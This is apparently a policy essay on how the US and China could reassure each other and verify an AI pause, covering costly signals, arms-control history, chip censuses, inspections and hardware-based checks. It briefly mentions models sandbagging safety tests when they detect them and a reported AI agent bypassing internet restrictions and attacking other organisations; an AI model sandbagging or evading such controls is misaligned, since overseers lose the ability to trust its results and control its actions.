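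Osgood called his method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Under his rules, as quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a state should announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy and invite the other side to respond in some form. It should spread the steps over several fields, such as science and trade as well as weapons, and take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates. It should continue for a considerable time even if the other side does not respond immediately. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed.

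Andrew Kydd, whose models of trust appeared in the last section, showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested a version of his model in which two states interact over two rounds. In our notation, a security-seeking state has C = 2, T = 1, R = 0 and S = −1. An exploitative state has C = 1 and T = 2, with the same R and S. The payoffs in the first round are α times as large as those in the second, so α measures the size of the first step. Each state knows its own type and thinks the other is security-seeking with probability t.

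If the first step is too small, an exploitative state cooperates for show and then cheats when more is at stake. If it is too large, even a security-seeking state doesn't dare to take it. With these payoffs, and with t below one half, we calculate that the first step separates the two kinds of state when

- 2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

When trust is 20 percent, the first step has to be between 40 and 67 percent as important as the second. When trust is 10 percent, the range shrinks to 20 to 25 percent. In theory a first step of the right size always exists, but deeply mistrustful states have little room for error in choosing it.

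In the laboratory, first steps of intermediate size worked best, as Kydd predicted. But security-seeking players cooperated much less often than the model implied, and low initial trust made it considerably harder for them to reassure each other. The players were individuals playing for money, not governments, but it would be surprising if governments found reassuring each other easier.

President Kennedy's diplomacy in 1963 is the best-known case of something like GRIT. In June he announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. A treaty that summer banned atmospheric tests but still allowed underground ones. By autumn progress was slowing. American allies, especially West Germany, objected, and an American election was approaching.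 The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, and relations would suffer if Washington did not respond to them.

It isn't clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recalled that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the first speech. Bundy also recalled that he hadn't heard of GRIT himself until many years later.

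### Three first moves

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. They went ahead with a long series of their own, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. After the last few Soviet tests in early November, all three countries observed a moratorium without a treaty for almost three years. On 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would resume testing, the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty tests, for which it must have been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later.

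A government that has just finished its tests loses little by promising to stop, so the Soviet Union's announcement was weak evidence that it meant to restrain itself. The moratorium itself did restrain all three countries, but they kept their laboratories and test sites and could resume testing almost at once. An AI pause that left every data centre running on other work would have the same weakness.

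On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and the United States had destroyed its stockpile by 1973. The renunciation helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. Giving up actual weapons was a much stronger act than promising to stop testing. But the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so it lost little by giving them up. The act also failed to convince the people who most needed convincing. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the secret Soviet programme that continued in breach of the convention, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own, which the public destruction of a stockpile could not disprove.

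On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Eight days later, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service, far faster than they could have by negotiating a treaty. The measures included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

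This is the most encouraging of the three cases and the closest to AI, because part of the motive was a shared fear of losing control. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised the question of who would end up with the Soviet weapons. However, years of reform and arms control had already built trust, and the weapons had lost much of their purpose as the Cold War ended. The first move probably affected how quickly the two sides cut their arsenals more than whether they did.

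In all three cases, the country that moved first gave up something it could spare, at least for a while. The lessons may therefore not carry over to frontier AI, which both governments regard as one of their most important assets.

### What would count as a signal in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test models. It counts licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, and tools that track the use of chips in data centres as instalment costs. Investment in AI models whose workings people can understand is a reducible cost, because it may pay off later.

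These examples cover many purposes besides restraint. To judge whether an act would show that a state means to hold back its frontier AI, we need to ask how much more it would harm a state planning a breakout than one that means to restrain itself.

| Act | Cost to an honest state | Extra cost to a state planning a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement about AI risk | Almost none | Almost none |
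| Publishing safety tests of released models | Effort and some commercial secrets | Little, because it can leave its secret models out |
| Domestic law limiting the training of frontier models | Lost revenue and political effort | It has to repeal the law openly or break it secretly |
| Opening data centres to the rival's inspectors | Exposure of secrets | The inspectors may discover the breakout |
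| Dismantling data centres or placing them under joint control | A slower response if the rival cheats | It loses the means of breaking out |

A law is more informative than the table suggests if courts and the press can expose a government that breaks it, and less so if they can't. This favours the United States, where companies and officials would struggle to hide a large illegal programme. Domestic measures also make good first steps because their value depends less on what the other side does. For example, Gorbachev's release of dissidents in the mid-1980s raised Western trust in him and was worthwhile even without an American concession. Similarly, a law requiring careful testing would protect Americans from accidents even if China ignored it. A cap on capability would be a stronger signal but would be much riskier.

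Opening data centres to inspectors is the most promising signal short of dismantling them. CSET warns that the transparency signals require can conflict with protecting privacy and security. The next section examines how much an inspector would have to see.

Yoder argues that an arms control agreement reassures a rival only if it favours that rival, because a state with hostile aims would also sign one that favoured itself. By this standard, an American offer to freeze AI at present levels would not reassure Beijing much, since an America that wanted to dominate China would also want to make its lead permanent. An offer that let China partly catch up would be far more convincing, but it would also be far harder to win support for in Washington.

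### When a company pauses

Both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their training in 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

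These pauses show that a leading developer will stop for a while if its own systems alarm it enough, even though it loses time in a fierce commercial race. But a company that cared only about its sales might also have paused after its agents had attacked other organisations, if only to avoid lawsuits.

The pauses reveal much less about Washington, which did not order them. CSET notes that companies' motives may differ from those of the state where they are based. President Trump responded to the call for a slower pace that September by insisting on keeping America's lead. Beijing would have been wrong to read the pauses as government policy.

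Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Someone who thinks this way could mistake a company's pause for a state's, or suspect that the government had moved the work somewhere secret.

Beijing could learn something about the American government from a company's pause only if the government adopted the pause, for instance by setting a legal condition for resuming training. CSET expects signals to be more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. Washington could probably learn more about Beijing from a pause by a leading Chinese company, because the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly, but Washington would find it harder to confirm that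 the pause was real.

### Chip controls as a mixed signal

The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips for several years, and the two governments describe the limits in opposite ways. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo presenting new rules as protection against national security risks. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of companies already subject to them and said it was closing a loophole. Liu's *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (2025) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the measure "extremely malicious" and accused Washington of "unreasonable suppression".

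Both descriptions could be sincere. Chip controls suit a cautious government as well as an ambitious one, so Beijing can learn very little from them about which it faces. They also help a state that is planning a breakout, which makes them the opposite of a costly signal of restraint.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued another rule, aimed mainly at Chinese companies' remote access to American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. They also need one for most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,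 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

The official explanation was that the rule stopped companies from getting round existing restrictions. Reuters' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* describes a department rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and adds that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. The rule could therefore have been a safeguard, a response to a scandal at home or a bargaining move. Yoder regards this kind of ambiguity as a serious obstacle to reassurance, because the other side can't tell what an act reveals until it knows which issue prompted it.

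Trump's own remarks were more conciliatory. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that he suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that he said he understood both sides of the argument. In Shenzhen he called Xi a friend, and the Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

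I think the rule should have made Beijing only slightly less confident that Washington was cautious. Suppose Beijing started with even odds, and thought a cautious American government would have issued the rule with a probability of 80 percent and one bent on dominance with a probability of 90 percent. Its confidence that Washington was cautious should then have fallen from 50 to 47 percent. The rule is poor evidence of a plan to hold China down, but it also gave officials in Beijing who already suspected such a plan no reassurance.

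China could more easily judge the intent behind the controls if Washington also did something that a government seeking dominance would avoid. For example, Washington could slow its own most advanced projects, or commit to relaxing the controls if China accepted limits that both sides could check.

### Promises that outlast a leader

Even a sincere promise may not survive a change of government. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) announced an article on Biden's executive order on AI that stressed clear signals in AI policy. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Restrictions on China have been just as changeable. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule on exports days before it left office. Nobody enforced the rule, and the rule of November 2026 formally repealed it. The department also suspended its rule on subsidiaries about six weeks after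 it took effect, following trade talks with China (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

The usual models of costly signals assume that a state's character is fixed, but elections can change it, and so can gaining enormous power. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem. Yoder quotes Fearon himself as doubting long-term promises because the penalties for breaking them attach less firmly to later leaders than to the leader who made them.

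The penalties may be weak in any case, because voters who dislike a rival country are unlikely to punish a president for breaking a promise to it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. In November 2026, Democrats in Congress were signalling that they would push for stricter chip controls, so an American president who promised to relax them would have faced more trouble at home for keeping the promise than for breaking it.

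Xi does not face a popular election, and China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, so his promises are less likely to end with a change of leader. But China has no independent legislature or press to punish him for breaking them. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump had about two years left in office at the time, and a pause in AI might have to last longer than that.

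The receiving government can change too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested both of Fearon's signals on members of the Israeli parliament. Both worked, but politicians with different general outlooks on foreign policy found them credible to different degrees. The same Chinese gesture might therefore convince one American president but not the next.

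AI adds a problem that Patell and Guest call *power shift*. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state that has gained overwhelming power. In Gan's example, a penalty of just over 0.7 deters a breakout when strategic control is worth 4. If more capable AI doubled the value of control to 8, C would rise to 4.3 and T to 6.4. The penalty would then have to exceed 2.1, and public embarrassment is unlikely to grow as much.

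Patell and Guest think reassurance is still possible. A rival may doubt that AI can bring such power, that the United States will gain it first, or that the United States would abuse it. Each of these doubts reduces the reassurance the rival needs. The rival may also need reassurance only while it expects to be behind.

Giving up physical capacity has an advantage over any promise because it also constrains later leaders. A new president can revoke an order in an afternoon but would need many months to replace a dismantled data centre, and the other country would have a good chance of noticing the construction.

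## What can be verified, and what inspection gives away

A government that dismantles a data centre in front of foreign inspectors has shown that it no longer has that one, but it may have others. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it has to help its rival rule out every place the capability could be hidden. *Verification* means collecting and checking evidence that a state is keeping its commitment, and much of the work is narrowing that search enough to finish it.

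The evidence a rival needs depends on the promise.

| Commitment | What the other side has to establish |
|---|---|
| A cap on the computing power used to train any one model | How many operations each large training run used, and that no run went unreported |
| A pause on all training above a threshold | That chips in known data centres are off or doing permitted work, and that no hidden data centre is big enough to matter |
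| A duty to test models for safety | Which model the developer tested, whether the tests were sound, and that the model in use is the one that passed |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into checking that a state has accurately described its declared uses of AI chips and checking that it has no undeclared ones. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out small experiments. It also warns that states could verify compliance with a rule perfectly and still have chosen the wrong rule, since a model that used less than a certain amount of computing power may still be unsafe.

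### Counting the chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. Only the hardware is a physical object that nobody can copy, so most proposals start there. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, lists what governments would want to know: where the chips are, what they are doing, and what the resulting AI can do.

Each state would declare its chips and data centres. Officials would compare the declarations with chipmakers' production and sales records, then visit randomly chosen sites to check that the chips were there. Nuclear safeguards are the obvious model, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods for what AI governance could borrow. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware,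 expect a chip census to cover a large share of chips fairly easily, because a few large companies own most of them and already keep records for export controls. Governments could start collecting those records now, though an international registry would need a new organisation to run it.

A census that covers most of a country's chips may still miss enough of them to hide a violation. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and a country has a million chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. About 8,000 of those chips could exceed the cap within a year, so the census would have to account for more than 99 percent of the country's chips to rule that out.

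An honest declaration would be harder for China, because it would have to include smuggled American chips held by its companies. Beijing might understate its total to protect those companies even if it intended to keep the agreement, and Washington could easily mistake this for preparation to cheat. An accurate count might therefore require an amnesty for smuggled chips.

Powerful gaming chips are another gap, since the best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them, because a state or company that bought enough for a frontier project would be hard to miss.

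### Watching from outside

Governments can look for undeclared data centres without asking anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses a term from nuclear arms control, *national technical means*, for methods that need little or no access to the other country. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and intelligence to monitor their agreements of the early 1970s.

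Existing satellites can spot a large new building with its own power supply and cooling equipment, and can detect the heat it gives off, which is a clue to how heavily its computers are being used. A state that left such a site out of its declaration would run a serious risk of being caught.

Smaller sites are harder to find. The 8,000 chips in the example would need around 10 megawatts of electricity, as many ordinary factories do, and a state could put them in an existing industrial building. Satellites also can't show what the chips are doing, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

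### Inspectors in the building

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which inspectors would continuously check how states used the chips in declared data centres. If the inspectors could not confirm that the chips were being used only for permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

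Inspectors can confirm that every chip at a known site is off using little more than seals, cameras and a power meter. They don't learn how capable the host's AI is, because a switched-off chip reveals nothing about anyone's models. The main cost is economic, since chips that are off can't serve customers.

A pause that let companies keep running their existing models would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to distinguish training from *inference*, the use of a finished model. The draft treaty would limit how quickly chips can exchange data, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to share their results constantly, while a finished model can run on a much smaller group. But Harack and colleagues note that recent "reasoning" models depend more on inference, so a state might make its AI more capable without a large conventional training run.

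At known sites, states could introduce inspection sooner than any other method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that physical access can often replace them. The draft treaty cites the domestic precedent of American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. This shows that an industry can operate under constant inspection, but those inspectors work for the plant's own government. An American company would have far more reason to object to Chinese officials inspecting its data centres.

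### Records of a training run

If chips stay on, inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed. The developer could, for example, keep a record that someone else can check.

- During training, the developer saves its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model. For each file it hands over a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string calculated from the contents. The string doesn't reveal the contents, but if the developer later produces the file, the inspector can confirm that nobody has altered it.
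- The inspector picks parts of the run at random and repeats them on trusted machines. If the developer's record is genuine, repeating the work from one snapshot should lead to the next.
- The inspector adds up the computing power that all the declared jobs needed and compares it with what the data centre could have supplied, judging by its electricity use. A large gap suggests undeclared work.

A method like this could show how much computing power a model used and what data went into it, which is most of what a cap requires. But Baker and colleagues list several problems that still need research. The same calculation on the same chips does not always give the same result, which makes it hard to tell an innocent difference from a false record. Inspectors would also need ways to recognise code and data designed to fool the check, and better estimates of how efficiently a job could have run.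 At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent error in that estimate is equivalent to 5,000 chips.

A duty to run safety tests is the hardest of the three commitments to verify. Even if the inspector knows which model the developer tested, the result may be misleading. A model that detects a test may *sandbag*, or perform worse than it can. If developers know the tests in advance, they can train their models to pass. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that states keep parts of their tests secret. The host would then want proof that the secret parts were not a way of stealing information, and researchers are only beginning to work out how to provide it.

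### Hardware that reports or limits its own use

Some leading AI chips already support *confidential computing*, which keeps a program's data hidden even from the owner of the machine and can produce a signed statement of which program ran. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually give the clearest view of how a state uses its chips, but each side would have to trust hardware that the other may have designed. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the full structure of a leading chip without destroying it. Chips with new verification features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock.

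Separate devices could be quicker. A *network tap* records the data passing between chips, and sensors measure the chips' electricity use. Engineers could fit some of these devices to existing data centres. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build them together or take samples apart. Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and installing them might take as little as several months with a determined effort, though full verification would take at least a year of serious work and perhaps a few years. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

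The research community is small, which is a reason for caution about its forecasts. Miles Brundage is an author of both reports. Aaron Scher and Onni Aarne, who wrote two of the other proposals discussed here, also contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues. People who design verification tools know the most about them but may also be inclined to believe the tools will work.

Aarne and Petrie study a more ambitious proposal called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would come with a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could sign statements about what the chip had done, or block computations that broke an agreed rule. If the two blocs did not trust each other's designs, each could supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed.

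Factories would also need supervision. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in a thousand in detail. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, but if only 100 had been, the chance would be 10 percent. Sampling alone would therefore protect much better against a large secret project than against the theft of one powerful model, for which a single compromised device might be enough.

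### People who might talk

Any large secret project needs people who know about it, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, alongside ordinary intelligence work. Spies might notice that a group of AI researchers had suddenly changed their habits, or that a new company had no obvious business. States could use all of these methods now, and they are among the few that might expose an undeclared data centre.

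Relying on insiders to expose a secret project is risky because nobody can predict who will talk. Suppose each person in the project has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 people would have a 92 percent chance of being exposed that year, but one with 50 people would have only a 22 percent chance. A government would also choose its most loyal people and watch them closely. As AI systems take over more research, secret projects will need fewer people, and this method will become less reliable.

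Verification can depend heavily on luck. After the Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors for years. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the truth came out only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States, where the press is free and employees can change jobs or go to court. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would risk far more. A system that relied mainly on whistleblowers would therefore reveal American cheating more readily than Chinese cheating, and Washington would have good reason to reject it.

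### What a cheat would gain

Hardware that only reports violations and hardware that blocks them lead to different kinds of agreement. Aarne and Petrie compare the two by how large a head start the first state to cheat would gain under each.

In a *verification-based* agreement, chips report what they do but don't stop anyone from breaking the rules. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, chips block forbidden computations, and changing the rules requires approval from all or most participating states. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the ruleset-based version may be less stable, even though it is stricter.

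Write V for the value of winning a race relative to mutual restraint, which they set at 1. Write p for the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w for the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth zero, as is a catastrophe. In the letters of the payoff table, and assuming that each side has an even chance in a race that both start together:

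- C = 1
- T = V(1 − p)w
- R = ½V(1 − p)
- S = V(1 − p)(1 − w)

Neither side gains by cheating as long as its chance of winning, w, is below 1 / (V(1 − p)), where V is the value of winning and p is the risk. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10 percent, the limit is 74 percent, so a state would gain from cheating only if its odds of winning were about three to one or better. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent.

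Aarne and Petrie add that if the risk is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile, however large the head start. They give the cut-off as 1/V, where V is the value of winning, but their own inequality implies 1 − 1/V. If V is 1.5, the risk therefore only has to exceed one third, rather than two thirds.

A smaller head start also reduces the trust each side needs. With V at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, the formula from the section on trust gives a threshold of 83 percent when the side that cheats first has a 70 percent chance of winning. If verification cuts that chance to 60 percent, the threshold falls to 42 percent.

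If one side leaves a verification-based agreement, the other can leave as soon as it finds out, so w stays fairly close to one half. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state might secretly discover how to disable the restrictions on its own chips. Its rival's chips would stay restricted until the rival found a way around the restrictions too, and the cheating state could build a lead in the meantime. A software flaw would be especially dangerous because it might unlock a huge number of chips at once.

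The stricter agreement, which builds the rules into the chips, has an advantage if relations break down openly. Under a verification-based agreement, both countries keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could turn to forbidden work within days. Built-in rules would slow this down. A country would also gain less by claiming that some chips had gone missing, because those chips would still be restricted.

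On balance, Aarne and Petrie favour verification, provided that the checks are fast and hard to evade. Their reasoning is sound on those terms, but their model may understate the appeal of cheating because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe. They acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat. A state with that preference would fear a race less and be more tempted to cheat.

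### Why ideas are harder to check

A chip count reveals little about how well a country uses its chips. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after three years a run at a cap of 10²⁶ operations will achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. A state could therefore stay within the cap and still build much more dangerous AI.

Researchers can do some work on algorithms on computers too small for any inspector to notice, and they can carry the results in their heads. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could regulate algorithms only by controlling the people who develop them, which they consider barely feasible. Limits on data are also difficult to verify, because a state can delete a dataset in front of witnesses but can't easily prove that it has kept no copy.

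Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because better algorithms also help the developers with the most computing power, who should stay ahead and could use their AI to defend against everyone else's. This argument is reasonable for an agreement about how the leaders develop AI, but much less convincing for a pause, in which the leaders have stopped and nobody is legitimately developing more advanced AI.

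The two countries could lower the cap as methods improved. Aarne and Petrie expect states to keep renegotiating such limits. But to set the right level, each country would have to know about the other's best methods, which are among the things it most wants to keep secret.

### How inspection can weaken the inspected state

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was afraid the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. Without those inspections he couldn't convince the world that the programmes had ended, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

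"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) bases its explanation on a model in which one state might secretly arm itself and another wants to monitor it. An agreement must meet two requirements. Under the *transparency requirement*, the inspectors must see enough to deter cheating. Under the *security requirement*, they must not learn so much that their government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If inspection close enough to deter cheating also reveals too much, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

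Inspection makes a secret breakout less attractive to the inspected state, but the secrets inspectors learn may raise T, the payoff from racing alone, for their own government. In the version of Gan's example where a lone racer's risk is 40 percent, T is 2.2 and C, the payoff from mutual restraint, is 2.5. If inspections gave Washington secrets worth more than 0.3 in a breakout, T would exceed C, and Washington would have a reason to break the agreement that it lacked before the inspections.

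In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if inspection gave nothing away, however strong the temptation to cheat, because perfect inspection would expose cheating immediately and leave the other state no worse off than if it had never agreed. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm. The model may fit an AI pause less well, since a state that has halted its own projects could need time to restart them.

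Their historical evidence mostly supports the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they might have revealed how weak its forces were. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

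How much an inspection gives away depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect less danger where civilian companies own the facilities and a free press already reports on them, and more in a secretive state whose army runs them. That suggests that China has more to fear from inspection than the United States. But AI complicates the comparison, because the most valuable secrets in an American data centre belong to a civilian company:

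- A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. In Gan's scenario, what the follower learns from the leader initially accounts for about four fifths of its progress, so one leak could cost the United States much of its lead.
- Algorithms are easier still to lose. An inspector who reads the code for a training run can remember a useful idea without taking any files.
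- Military and intelligence agencies use similar chips for secret work. A list of their locations would tell an enemy what to attack, but an exemption for them would give a cheat somewhere to hide.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that states also want to protect a technology's civilian uses. A government could accept inspectors at a missile factory more easily than at the data centres that run its banks and hospitals.

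### Checking without seeing

The main reply to Coe and Vaynman is that a computer could inspect and report only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) similarly argues that verification technology would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

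The 2025 report by Harack and colleagues describes how this might work. Suppose Washington wants to check a Chinese training run:

- Hardware in the Chinese data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and model. It could use the confidential-computing features of existing chips or new devices in the network.
- China sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre, which the two countries have built together and guard together.
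- The machines there confirm that the files match the commitments, then run the agreed checks along with any secret tests that Washington has supplied.
- Only the answer leaves the building. Washington learns whether the run kept to the rules, but it never sees the model.

For military users, the report suggests sealing chips in containers that inspectors examine before the army moves them to undisclosed places. Sensors would keep monitoring what the chips were doing without revealing where they were.

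This is a serious proposal because it aims to detect cheating without revealing secrets. But it works only for computations that pass through the system, and a country would not submit files from a hidden data centre. Both countries would also be putting some of their most valuable secrets in one building. If one side found a security flaw and kept quiet about it, the other might go on trusting a system that was leaking its secrets.

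Even a perfect verification system would reveal something through its results. If a model fails a test for dangerous biological knowledge, the inspecting country learns that its rival has a model with that knowledge. Confirming that a training run stayed below a cap reveals much less. A testing agreement is therefore more likely than a cap to intensify the competition over capabilities that Armstrong and colleagues warned about.

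Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could with five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years.

### Three treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons without providing for routine inspections. The Soviet Union continued its programme in secret. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

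In the 1990s, governments tried to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it because it feared losing trade secrets, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Harack and colleagues suggest that the great powers have also tolerated the lack of verification because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Few officials would say the same about a secret superintelligence project. The convention shows how easily a state can break an agreement that nobody can check, but it is weaker evidence about what states would accept if they thought their survival depended on it.

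The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how much intrusion rivals can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so American inspectors could X-ray part of a missile in its canister to tell which it was, without touring the factory.

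Coe and Vaynman see the INF negotiations as support for their theory. An earlier round failed when the two sides believed inspection would give too much away, and a later one succeeded when they considered that risk fairly mild. The treaty's complete ban on the missiles also helped, since even one would be a violation. An agreement to switch off every chip at a site would have the same simplicity, but one that left some chips running would not.

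The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The inspections may have prevented cheating while they lasted, but the later dispute isn't proof of that, because US-Russian relations had also become much worse by then.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them to hide their design. The two countries used this method for years, and it is a simple physical version of the privacy-preserving checks that researchers now propose for AI.

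The New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in what the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* calls the treaty's transparency process. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The inspection methods had worked, but they depended on both governments being willing to let each other's inspectors in.

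Like missile production, frontier training currently needs large sites and specialised equipment that other countries can count. Research into better algorithms is harder to verify because, like biological research, it can happen in ordinary buildings and its results are easy to hide. If algorithms keep reducing the computing power that dangerous AI requires, AI will become harder to verify even as the hardware for checking it improves.

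## How quickly cheating must be caught

If a secret AI programme needs only one year to overtake the other side, inspectors who find it after two years are too late. The *response window* is the time a state has to respond to a breakout before it becomes decisive. A pause is safe only if evidence of cheating is likely enough to turn up within that window.

Gan built a game to work out how likely detection must be to deter cheating, and whether the two countries would pay for the monitoring. The players are a leader and a follower with the payoffs from the worked example: C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Without monitoring, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they race. As before, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

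### The steps of the game

The game covers a single round of decisions at a public review of the agreement.

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the average number of findings a month that the system would produce about a country that was cheating.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race and get R.
3. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance. In the example the price is 27 times m.
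4. Each country pauses or secretly advances, without seeing the other's choice.
5. If only one country advances, the monitoring may expose it. Findings are always true, and both governments see them.
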